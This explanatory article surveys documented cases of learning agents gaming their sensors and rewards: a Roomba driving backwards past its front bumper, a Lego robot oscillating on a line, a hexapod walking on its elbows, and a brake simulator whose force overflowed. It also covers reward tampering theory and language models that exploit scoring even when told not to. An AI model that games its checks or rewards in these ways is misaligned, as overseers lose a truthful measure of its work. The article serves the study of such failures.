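# Documented cases of learning agents gaming physical and camera sensors

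## How a sensor reading becomes a reward or a penalty

Learning agents are programs that adjust their behaviour to score higher, and they sometimes do so by exploiting the instrument that produces the score. A robot vacuum learned to drive backwards because its bump sensors faced forwards, and a simulated gripper learned to hover where human judges thought it was holding an object. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the wider phenomenon, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It does not require a faulty sensor. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face without putting the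 block on the blue one.

The measurement there was accurate, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to measure. When a score depends on a switch, a force reading or a camera, the agent's actions can also create conditions in which the measurement is wrong.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training changes the policy over many attempts, so that actions that tended to precede a high total reward become more frequent. Because the long-run total counts, an agent can learn to accept a low reward now to get higher rewards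 later.

In evolutionary search, a fitness function scores each candidate in a population. The search program copies the high scorers with small random changes, drops many of the others, and repeats the cycle. For a legged robot, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, suggest the distance it walks before falling as an intuitive fitness function. Because the changes are random, all the improvement comes from selecting candidates by score.

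In both methods, the score is the agent's only information about what the designers want, so a policy that scores well in a way they didn't intend is rewarded exactly as much as one that does the job.

### From event to number

Suppose a cart carries parcels through a storeroom, and its designers fit a switch behind the front bumper because they do not want it to hit the shelves. When the cart hits a shelf (the true event), the bumper gives way and closes the switch (the sensor). A program checks the switch ten times a second and records 1 if it is closed and 0 if it is open. The training software multiplies that number by a weight and subtracts the result from the cart's reward. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led up to the collision slightly less likely.

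Each link can miss the event. A parcel on top of the cart may hit the shelf without the bumper touching it. A glancing knock may close the switch for a twentieth of a second, between two checks. With a camera, the chain also includes a person or a neural network that judges the image, and a single flat image leaves out much of the information about depth. "Instrument" here means the whole chain, including any judge. A blind spot is a set of situations in which the event happens but the instrument cannot register it.

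In a simulator, the chain from reading to reward is shorter and may include no physical sensor. The robot-arm study *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a formula to detect collisions. It counts a collision when the working end of the arm is horizontally inside a pillar and within the pillar's height range. The pillars have no solid body, so the arm can pass through one and still reach its goal, receiving a penalty for each step spent inside. The formula checks only the end of the arm, so a forearm inside a pillar would not count as a collision.

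Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the gap between event and reading into mathematical form. Every situation *s* has a true reward *ṙ*, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward *r̂*, which is what the agent receives. A corruption function *C* connects the two:

*r̂* = *C*ₛ(*ṙ*)

Where the instrument works, *C* leaves the number unchanged. In their example of a failure, an imaginary household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, *C* turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the expected sum of *r̂*, so it stays in the shower. Random sensor noise is a milder problem because it averages out over many readings. The shower error is always in the same direction, and further training only makes the robot better at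 reaching the shower.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how readings can go wrong, no agent can work out which of its readings are false. They measure the effect by regret, the amount of true reward a policy forgoes compared with the best possible policy. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world, with true reward *ṙ*, with another in which the true reward is 1 − *ṙ* and the corruption function undoes the reversal. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means that the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. The robot in the shower, for example, cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

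This result assumes the designer knows nothing about how a sensor fails, but designers of real sensors usually know something. Everitt and colleagues also find that richer data can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors. The added information must come from a source other than the suspect reading.

### Penalties and limits

Designers often express harm as a separate number, a cost *c*, and there are two usual ways of using it. The simpler is a weighted penalty:

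maximise the expected sum of (*r* − *w* × *c*)

The weight *w* sets how much task reward it takes to offset a given amount of harm. In the robot-arm study, collisions have a weight of 0.2 in a sum that also includes distance from the goal and time taken. Choosing the weight is difficult. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even a penalty of 100 does not rule out collisions, since an agent may still collide if it expects the reward it gains elsewhere to exceed the penalty.

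The alternative is a limit, here in the form used in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

maximise the expected sum of *r*, subject to the expected sum of *c* being at most *d*

This set-up is called a constrained Markov decision process. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it, the environment sends the agent cost signals alongside the reward, and the agent must find a policy that gets as much reward as possible while keeping each cost under its limit, *d*. Extra reward cannot make up for a cost above *d*. The limit applies to the average cost, so a single run can exceed it. Once the average is under *d*, the agent gets no reward for reducing it further.

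Both formulas contain *c*, the harm that actually occurs. In its place, the training software uses the instrument's reading, which can be written *ĉ* by analogy with the observed reward. With a penalty, the agent gives up reward to keep *ĉ* low. With a limit, a policy can comply perfectly while doing any amount of harm that does not show in *ĉ*. Keeping reward and cost separate solves the problem of setting an exchange rate between them, but it does not correct errors in the measured cost.

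### Three ways to lower a measured cost

An agent can lower *ĉ* by doing less harm, by doing harm where the sensor does not register it, or by changing the reading. For example, suppose the storeroom cart gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. The penalty subtracts 1 for each recorded knock, and the limit is 2 recorded knocks per run. Driving normally, the cart delivers 20 parcels and hits the shelves 10 times.

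The robot could slow down, deliver 15 parcels and hit the shelves twice. It could stack its load so that the parcels usually hit the shelves before the bumper does. It would then still make 20 deliveries and hit the shelves 10 times, but the switch would record only 2 of those hits. Or it could start each run by driving over a kerb to shake the switch's cable loose. This would take as long as one delivery, and the switch would record no hits for the rest of the run.

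| Behaviour | Parcels | True knocks | Recorded knocks | Score with recorded knocks | Score with true knocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slower driving | 15 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Load takes the blows | 20 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Cable shaken loose | 19 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Under the penalty, training favours the loose cable, with a score of 19. Under the limit, three of the four behaviours comply, and training favours letting the load take the blows because it makes the most deliveries of the three. If the software could count true knocks, training would favour slower driving in both cases. The numbers are invented, and others would favour different behaviours, but the careful policy is always at a disadvantage because it gets its low reading by making fewer deliveries, while exploiting the blind spot in this example loses none.

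This can happen even if the cart has no concept of a switch. If it crosses the kerb once during random exploration and its score then improves, training will make it more likely to cross the kerb again. Whether the cart discovers this depends partly on the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so small errors in the specification matter more as algorithms improve.

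Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for cases in which an agent manipulates the physical embodiment of its objective, such as the computer that stores the reward. Their mathematics does not sharply separate tampering from a blind spot, because in both the observed reward differs from the true one. The difference matters to an engineer in practice. A second switch mounted higher up would catch the blows to the load, but it would not help much against the kerb, because it would have a cable too.

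### How such episodes come to be recorded

Most of what is known about agents gaming their instruments comes from anecdotes, which researchers have made some effort to collect properly. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to evolutionary computation mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who had done the work supplied the accounts and became co-authors. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended the exercise to the rest of machine learning with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented and 10 from the public record, such as interviews, blog posts and papers. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020 from existing lists and other researchers' contributions.

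First-hand testimony is better evidence than hearsay, but memories can be wrong, and a recollection gives an outsider less to check than a video or published code. The collections also overlap. *Specification gaming* and *AI Finds A Way* both include the gripper, but both entries come from the same 2017 experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues measure how often such things happen. Both groups asked for surprises, with particular emphasis in the 2026 call on ones that "could be seen as unsafe", so uneventful experiments were left out. On the other hand, an unknown number of surprises are never published because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, researchers tend to treat them as bugs, fix them, and publish only the final successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues may well be right that surprise is common in digital evolution,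 but 32 stories chosen from 90 cannot establish this without some count of the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. They leave a survey of practitioners to future work.

Researchers have measured gaming rates for language models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave frontier models eight tasks with exploitable scoring, and every model gamed most of the eight at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning gamed 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Explicit instructions not to exploit the scoring reduced the behaviour in most models but did not end it.

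The best-known cautionary tale in the field has no known primary source. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly at first but fails on new pictures, and someone notices that the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compiles versions of the tale and finds that they disagree about nearly everything, including the decade, the army, the number of photographs, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or the way a laboratory developed the film. The citations lead only to other retellings, notably one that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992.

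The essay traces the probable origin to a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email, half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. There is no sign that anyone tested the suggestion. A real project of the period, at the company Philco-Ford, did look for tanks in aerial photographs, but its link to Fredkin's remark is conjecture. Its researchers reported no such failure in their published work, and they were already using an image-processing step that removed absolute brightness.

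Retellings can distort well-documented experiments in the same way. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice the flaw. An article published the following year described it as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

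## The robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards

In November 2018 a Twitter user posting as Custard Smingleigh described, in three sentences, an experiment with a Roomba robot vacuum. Smingleigh had connected a neural network to the robot to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward scheme encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, quotes Smingleigh as saying that the robot "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back".

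The robot had a blind spot at its back and, according to Smingleigh, exploited it without damaging or altering the bumper. Smingleigh does not say how the behaviour was discovered or whether it was fixed.

### Where the bumper is

The Roomba has a bumper only at the front because its designers meant it to drive forward. Its co-inventor Joe Jones describes the basic program in *Don't Fear the Robot* (2020). One routine constantly drives the robot forward. Another monitors two switches on the front bumper and spins the robot right when the left switch closes, or left when the right one closes. Because the robot is round, with its wheels on the diameter, it can always turn on the spot to get away from an obstacle. It therefore has little need to reverse under this program, and switches at the back would have little to detect. Smingleigh's network replaced the program, and nothing then kept the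 robot from driving backwards.

An owner's computer can control a Roomba through a serial port. iRobot (2015) specifies the commands and signals for the 600 series. The bumper has one bit for the left and one for the right, set to 1 for a bump and 0 for none, and the robot updates both every 15 milliseconds. Six infrared sensors, which the company calls the light bumper, detect nearby objects from the left side round the front to the right. None of the 58 sensor packets reports contact at the back, but the drive command accepts any speed from −500 to 500 millimetres per second, with negative numbers for reverse.

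The robot's built-in protection against falls also depends on direction. A program can drive the wheels only in Safe or Full mode. In Safe mode, the motors stop if the robot detects a drop, such as the top of a staircase, while moving forward. When it is moving backward, a detected drop stops it only if it is turning with a radius smaller than its own. The robot also stops in either direction if a wheel drops, but by then the wheel may already be over the edge. Full mode turns these protections off. A bump does not stop the robot in either mode.

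iRobot later dealt with this second blind spot directly. Its Create 3, a programmable robot derived from the Roomba, again has a bumper and proximity sensors at the front, and iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* explains that its cliff sensors are at the front too. By default, therefore, the robot may back up only briefly, and only after it has first travelled forward over the same ground. If a program tries to go further, the robot brakes and refuses to reverse until it has driven forward again. The company restricted the movement and left the sensors where they were. With that limit in force, Smingleigh's robot could not have spent its time driving backwards.

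Smingleigh does not name the model, but iRobot's document for the older 500 series gives the same wheel speeds and Safe mode rule, so the explanation works for either series. It is not known what other sensors the robot had, or whether Smingleigh used the serial interface.

### Forwards against backwards

The tweet contains no numbers, but invented ones show why reversing would pay. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every 10 centimetres it travels and loses 10 points for every recorded bump:

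score = distance in centimetres / 10 − 10 × recorded bumps

In one minute at 30 centimetres per second, the vacuum covers 18 metres and earns 180 points. Driving forwards at that speed, it hits 6 things. At 25 centimetres per second, it earns 150 points and hits 1. In reverse at the higher speed, it hits 9, because any sensors that could detect obstacles face the other way. The last two columns of the table show the effects of two possible repairs.

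| Behaviour | Points for distance | True hits | Score as designed | Score if only forward distance counts | Score if every hit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 180 | 6 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Careful, forwards | 150 | 1 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Fast, backwards | 180 | 9 | 180 | 0 | 90 |

The scheme gives its highest score to the behaviour with the most collisions. Even if the robot reversed at 24 centimetres per second, slower than it drives forwards, it would earn 144 points, more than it would for driving carefully.

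A designer who saw the robot hitting furniture might raise the penalty, which would make the problem worse. At 20 points a bump, careful driving would drop to 130 points and fast forward driving to 60, but reversing would stay at 180 because the bumper doesn't register collisions in reverse.

The example leaves out the time lost in collisions. If each hit delays the robot by one second, reversing loses 27 points and careful driving loses 2.5, so reversing still scores higher, 153 to 137.5. Once each hit delays the robot by more than about 1.6 seconds, careful driving scores higher, and the reward for speed is enough to discourage collisions, even those that no switch registers.

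That protection depends on how the program measures speed. The Roomba calculates distance from its wheels' rotation. If it backed into a sofa and its wheels kept slipping on a smooth floor, it could keep earning points without moving. iRobot includes a sensor that reads 1 when the robot is making forward progress and 0 when it is not, but it always reads 0 in reverse, whether the robot is backing across the room or stuck against the sofa.

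### Two conditions and two repairs

Reversing earns the most reward in this example only because the bumper covers just one side and the reward counts speed in either direction. Correcting either flaw makes careful forward driving the best of the three behaviours, as the last two columns of the table show.

The second condition is that the reward presumably used the size of the speed and ignored its sign, a choice Smingleigh must have made, perhaps without noticing. The Roomba reports distance as positive for forwards and negative for backwards, so a program that used this figure unaltered would have subtracted points for reversing.

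Rewarding only forward speed is therefore an easy fix, but the robot still cannot detect bumps from behind, and the scoring of reverse travel matters. If reversing neither earned nor lost points, the robot could drive forwards across a clear metre of floor, back up, and repeat. It would earn 90 points a minute, and its sensors would record no bumps when it backed into something. Careful driving would earn 140, but with a penalty of 100 points a bump it would earn only 50, less than going back and forth. Subtracting points for reverse travel closes this loophole, because each trip back cancels the points earned on the trip out.

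A designer can also remove the reverse command. The simulated Roomba in Chuchro (2022), *Simulating Coverage Path Planning with Roomba*, can only turn or drive forward, so the problem does not arise. Removing the command does not work for every robot, since a Lego robot without one still managed to back up.

The other repair is to detect collisions from any direction. An accelerometer measures changes in motion, so it can register a jolt from the front or the back. In the example, catching even 5 of the 9 hits in reverse would lower the score for reversing to 130, below the score for careful driving. But the accelerometer would need a threshold to separate collisions from ordinary vibration, and training could then favour hits soft enough to stay under it. Another possible signal on the 600 series is the current drawn by each wheel motor, which should rise when the robot pushes against something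 solid.

Another hobbyist did use an accelerometer to detect collisions, on a small robot that learned to steer around a flat from camera images. The robot received a penalty for each collision and nothing for simply driving. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could keep up as long as it had enough space. The accelerometer readings were accurate, and the robot really was avoiding collisions. The hobbyist had to add a penalty that grew whenever the robot was not driving straight. The Roomba example has the same weakness, because driving forward in a fast circle on a clear patch of floor would score 180 in all three columns.

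The accelerometer robot's network controlled only the steering, at a fixed speed, and a separate routine backed the robot away after each collision. The robot therefore does not show that an accelerometer deters reversing. Its builder reports that it learned to avoid some obstacles but not unfamiliar ones.

### A robot that kept its sensors in front

An older experiment had an uneven set of sensors and a score that ignored direction, and yet its robots learned to drive with their better-equipped side in front. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994), Floreano and Mondada used evolutionary search to train the neural network of a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. It had eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Its task was to move about a narrow looping corridor without touching the walls, and the fitness function was

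Φ = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average speed of the wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds, and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1. The formula rewards going fast, going straight and keeping clear of walls. Floreano and Mondada point out that it has two equal maxima, one for each direction of travel.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), by Floreano and Keller, reports that within 100 generations most of the robots could move around without collisions. The best ones in all three populations drove with the six-sensor side in front. Robots that initially drove the other way were more likely to run into corners, and so less likely to be selected. The best robots also settled at about half their top speed, presumably the kind of careful driving Smingleigh had hoped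 for. Their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and collisions became frequent when the researchers artificially raised the speed.

So the two conditions that led the Roomba to reverse are not always enough. One likely reason is that the Khepera had only two sensors at the back, but they could still sharply lower its score if it reversed into a wall. The terms of the formula multiply, so a robot going straight at full speed scores 0.9 when its highest proximity reading is 0.1, and only 0.1 when that reading is 0.9.

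The Khepera's sensors provided both the score and the network's information about the corridor, and they responded before contact. A robot that drove with its two-sensor side in front therefore gave up much of the information it needed for steering. A bump switch responds only on contact, so a Roomba whose network received only the bumper signals would lose nothing by driving backwards, while one that also used the infrared sensors would lose some information. Smingleigh does not say which signals the network received.

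Smingleigh's apparent choice to ignore direction was not unusual. In 2017, *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots* applied the 1994 formula, with absolute wheel speeds, to robots with five infrared sensors in front and two behind. In 2025, *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots* used a version of the formula in which each motor is either on or off.

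### How good the evidence is

The tweet is a first-hand account, which makes it stronger evidence than the story about the tanks, but there is no known paper, code, training log or video to check it against. There is also no known repeat of the experiment or later account by Smingleigh. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* lists the tweet as its only original source and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on.

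The tweet's ID number encodes its posting time, which was early on 8 November 2018 (UTC). Similar stories were circulating that week. Three days later, Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) publicised the list of gaming examples but did not mention the Roomba. The stories in circulation could have prompted someone to recall a real experiment or to make up a joke. The hardware makes the story more plausible, since the bumper is where Smingleigh implies and the wheels run equally fast in both directions.

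Even if Smingleigh's account is accurate, it omits the most important fact, which is whether the robot hit anything while driving backwards. Collisions seem likely, because a robot with no rear sensors can do little to avoid furniture behind it, but this is an inference. If the robot reversed around an open floor without touching anything, it did what Smingleigh wanted, though it looked odd.

The cause is also uncertain. If the score treats both directions alike, a robot with bumpers all round might also settle on reversing, perhaps in as many as half of training runs, so one run cannot show that the missing rear bumper was responsible. Someone could test this by training the robot several times with a rear bumper and several times without one, and filming it to count the actual collisions.

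## A line-following robot and a six-legged walker whose sensors read correctly

The Roomba could drive backwards because its drive command accepted negative speeds. A Lego robot with no command for reversing also learned to back up, and this earned it reward because it really did stay on the line it was supposed to follow.

*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) examined whether the programmable robot kits were suitable for teaching the subject. The learning program ran on the robot itself. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and received reward for staying on the track. It learned to alternate left and right turns, which moved it backward along a straight section, instead of following the track forward around a curve.

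### How two turns make a reverse gear

Alternating left and right turns can move the robot backwards, depending on how it makes them. Suppose it has two driven wheels 12 centimetres apart, and it turns left by running the left wheel back 2 centimetres while the right wheel stands still. The robot pivots on its right wheel, and its front swings about 9.5 degrees to the left. The midpoint between the wheels is half as far from the pivot as the left wheel, so it moves back about 1 centimetre. If the robot then turns right by running the right wheel back 2 centimetres, it returns to its original heading and the midpoint moves back another centimetre, leaving the robot about 2 centimetres behind where it started.

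Alternating turns would carry the robot forwards if it turned by running the outer wheel forwards, but would only swing it from side to side on the spot if it ran the wheels equally in opposite directions. Vamplew's robot must therefore have made turns that included some backward movement, either by design or because the wheels slipped unevenly.

An example with invented numbers shows why this earned a high reward. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each step on the line and nothing for a step off it. Over 100 steps, a robot that goes round the track but spends 10 steps off the line at the bends earns 90 points. A robot that drives to the end of the straight, backs up and drives forward again earns 100. Even if the first robot learned to take the bends perfectly, it could only match the second, because the reward includes nothing for progress around the track.

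The learning algorithm may have strengthened this preference. Vamplew used Sarsa, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

*r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action the robot takes next, and *γ* is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A robot that is still learning takes some actions at random to discover their effects. Since *a*′ may be one of these, Sarsa's estimates reflect the reward lost through random actions. A random turn is more likely to take the robot off the line on a bend than on a straight, so Sarsa gives bends a lower value than they would have if the robot stopped acting at random.

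### What the line sensor could not measure

The list does not name the robot's sensor. It was probably a light sensor, since Mindstorms kits of the period included one and it can tell a dark line from a pale floor when pointed downwards. A light sensor gives the same reading everywhere on the line, so it cannot distinguish one end of the straight from the other, or either from the far side of the track. A reward for reaching a new position therefore could not be based on its readings.

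Measuring progress would require another instrument, such as an overhead camera or a counter on each wheel. Even a reward for progress can go wrong. The list includes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that learned to ride in circles around a goal because it gained reward for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away.

A designer using only the light sensor could reward forward steps on the line and give nothing for turns. If a forward step covers 2 centimetres, a robot that takes 10 forward steps along the straight needs 20 turns to back up to its starting point, so it earns 10 points in 30 steps. Going round the track would earn more points if more than a third of the robot's steps were forward steps on the line. The designer could also change the turns so that only the outer wheel moves, and only forwards. The robot could then no longer back up, though it could still turn round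 and drive back. The list does not record which repair, if any, Vamplew made.

The entry credits Vamplew as its source and cites a peer-reviewed conference paper, so this case is better documented than the Roomba's. The entry leaves out how many times the robot learned to reverse and how long the learning took.

A robot can drive in reverse without gaming its task. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved control programs for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the robots backed into the light while facing the dark. This surprised the researchers, but the robots had done the whole task, whereas Vamplew's robot had done only the part of its task that earned reward.

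### The fastest gait for every pattern of foot contact

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage. They prepared thousands of gaits in a simulator, so that a robot with a broken leg could try some of them and find one that still worked. They described each gait by six numbers, the proportion of time each leg spends touching the ground. A gait that barely uses one leg is a promising choice when that leg is missing.

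To find these gaits, the researchers used an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites, which keeps the fastest gait of each type in a table with one cell per type. An ordinary search for speed would keep only the fastest gaits overall. They sorted each leg's contact time into five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible cells for the six legs.

The search begins with 400 random gaits. Each gait consists of 36 settings that control how the joints move, and the program simulates it for 5 seconds. Its score is the distance the robot covers in a chosen direction. Every 30 milliseconds, the program also records a 1 for each leg touching the ground and a 0 for each leg that is not. The averages of these records determine the gait's cell. If the cell is empty, or the gait already there is slower, the program stores the new one.

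After the first 400, the program makes each new gait by copying a random one from the table and giving every setting a 5% chance of changing, so about two settings change on average. The copy may belong in a different cell from its parent, and it competes only with the gait already in the cell where it belongs. A slow gait can therefore survive for the whole search if no faster one uses the legs in the same proportions, and its descendants may be fast gaits of another type. Cully and colleagues ran 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, and ended with a table of around 13,000 gaits.

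One cell was for gaits in which none of the six feet ever touched the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this cell would be impossible to fill, but the search filled it. The researchers saw on video that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The robot presumably touched the ground with its feet before it flipped, but the program ignored the first few tenths of a second. The researchers wanted to measure the gait after it had settled into a repeating cycle, without counting the robot's initial position. Other experiments have needed a similar delay to prevent gaming. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, and they grew tall and fell over. Sims had to let each creature settle before rewarding its movement.

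The zero also depends on two details of the measurement. If the program rounded each average to the nearest of the five values, a foot could touch the ground for almost an eighth of the time and still count as 0. Cully and colleagues write that the program recorded whether each leg was in contact with the ground, which would include contact by an elbow. But the elbow gait could have ended up in the zero cell only if the program checked the feet alone, which is how Lehman and colleagues describe it.

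The four people who wrote the 2014 paper also co-wrote the collection that tells this story, and there is a video of the gait. Cully and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could repeat the search, but because the search is random, a new table might not contain the same gait. The team made eight tables for the main experiments, and Lehman and colleagues do not say in how many of them the robot walked on its elbows.

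### A false reading and a true reading of the wrong quantity

Both robots' sensors read correctly. A designer can distinguish a false reading from a true reading of the wrong quantity by imagining a perfect sensor that measures the same thing. Vamplew's robot would still earn the same reward for going back and forth with a perfect line sensor, but the Roomba would have been penalised for every collision at its rear if its collision detector had been perfect.

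Whether a sensor's reading is correct depends on what the sensor is supposed to measure. The Roomba's reading was correct for its front bumper but not for collisions in general.

Cully and colleagues also had to deal with false readings when a robot turned over. Software used images from a depth camera mounted on top of the physical robot to estimate how far it had travelled. The estimates were usually accurate. On 40 gaits that the researchers also measured by hand, the median reading was 2.2% too low. But when a damaged robot flipped over, the software could wrongly report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards.

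An undamaged robot typically reached 0.32 metres per second, or 1.6 metres in a 5-second trial, so a false reading of 3 metres would have made a fall look like the best gait. The search for a replacement gait ended when a tested gait reached at least 90% of the best performance predicted for any gait, and a reading that high would probably have ended it with the robot on its back. To prevent this, Cully and colleagues counted any distance below zero or above 2 metres as zero, although a false reading between those limits would still have been accepted.

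A perfect distance sensor would have solved that problem, but the elbow gait would still have been in the table because the simulator already measured distance and foot contact correctly.

Vamplew's robot fits the definition of specification gaming because it met the stated objective without following the track as intended. The elbow gait is harder to classify this way, because the researchers had asked for the fastest gait with each combination of contact times and got one for a combination they had thought impossible. Lehman and colleagues list the gait under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", separately from their cases of misspecified fitness functions.

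That classification is reasonable for the simulator, but the gait might not be valid on the physical robot. Turning over would put the camera underneath, where it might be damaged or blocked. But the table was meant to provide alternatives for a damaged robot, and one that had lost the use of its feet might need to walk on its elbows.

### What a rule about contact or position leaves open

"Stay on the line" worked as a safety rule, since Vamplew's robot would have been safe on the straight if the floor on either side had been dangerous. But this rule was the entire reward, and an agent can obey a prohibition without doing anything useful, in this case by standing still on the line.

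A rule of "no foot contact" could have the opposite problem, where an agent does its task but still causes the harm the rule was meant to prevent. If the rule exists to protect a delicate floor, a robot walking on its elbows may scratch it just as badly, though the same gait is a good solution if the aim is to protect delicate feet. The contact readings are identical in both cases, so a better foot sensor would not help. To protect the floor, the designer needs to measure contact or pressure from every part of the robot's body.

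A strong enough penalty could make such a gait attractive even in an ordinary search for speed. Suppose a normal gait covers 1.6 metres in a trial with each foot on the ground half the time, and the elbow gait covers 0.5 metres. If the designer subtracts *w* times the average contact time, the scores are:

normal gait: 1.6 − 0.5*w*
elbow gait: 0.5

The elbow gait scores higher once *w* exceeds 2.2. Raising the penalty to make the robot tread more lightly could therefore lead it to move on its back instead. If foot contact were banned entirely, the elbow gait would be the only one of the two that complied, however slow it was.

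Separate scores can make a missing result easier to notice. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes systems in which each value has its own objective, including some that balance performance against safety. If Vamplew's robot had received one score for staying on the line and another for progress around the track, going back and forth would have earned the maximum on the first and almost nothing on the second. But the designer would still have had to think of including progress as an objective and fit a sensor to measure it.

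Designers can use MAP-Elites to look for unwanted behaviour before adopting a rule. A designer who planned to forbid foot contact could run the search in a simulator and watch the fastest gait in the zero-contact cell. Cully and colleagues noticed the elbow gait because they had expected that cell to stay empty. The method helps less when the designer expects a cell to be full. If a table sorted line-following robots only by time on the line, a robot that went back and forth would share a cell with one that went round the track perfectly, and the cell would not look unusual.

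## The aircraft brake whose measured force overflowed to zero

The researchers discovered the elbow gait because it filled a cell they had expected to stay empty. An unexpected result also alerted Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, to a problem in 1997. He was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft and expected this to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that near-perfect programs appeared almost immediately. The fault was in the simulator that calculated the forces. Lehman and colleagues say that a huge force overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, but Feldt's own earlier account gives a different cause.

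### The brake and its score

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system for stopping aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted many different programs for this computer, so that several could vote and overrule one that made a mistake. He produced them by genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search in which the candidates are computer programs.

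A program runs once for every 10 metres of cable that rolls out. It receives the length of cable already out and the drum's turning speed, and it returns the pressure for the next 10 metres. It does not receive the aircraft's mass, which ranges from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, or its landing speed, from 30 to 100 metres per second.

Not knowing the aircraft's mass makes the task difficult. The most energetic aircraft has 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy, so stopping it within the 335 metres available takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons. The same force would slow the lightest aircraft at 6.7 times the acceleration of gravity, far more than the pilot is allowed to experience.

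The simulator calculates the landing in steps of 62.5 milliseconds and checks four measurements:

| Measurement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Under 335 metres, and as close as possible to a target distance |
| Force in the cable or tape | At most 360 kilonewtons |
| Deceleration of the pilot | At most 2.8 *g* |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | Within the aircraft's structural limit, which varies with its mass and speed |

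Each measurement has its own penalty, so lower scores are better and a perfect program scores 0. A program that lets the aircraft overrun receives 80% of the maximum penalty for distance, plus up to another 20% depending on how fast the aircraft is still moving at the 335-metre mark. This speed-based penalty lets selection favour a program that nearly stops the aircraft over one that hardly brakes. In half the experimental settings, a program that meets a requirement still receives a small penalty that shrinks as its performance improves. The fitness function sums the penalties over 25 simulated landings.

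The published results come from after the simulator was repaired, and they show how hard the task is. Feldt ran the search 80 times, with 1,000 programs evolving for 200 generations each time, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. On average, these programs broke at least one limit in 1,299 of the 10,000 landings. The best of them failed in 392 and the worst in 3,609.

### How a huge force can read as zero

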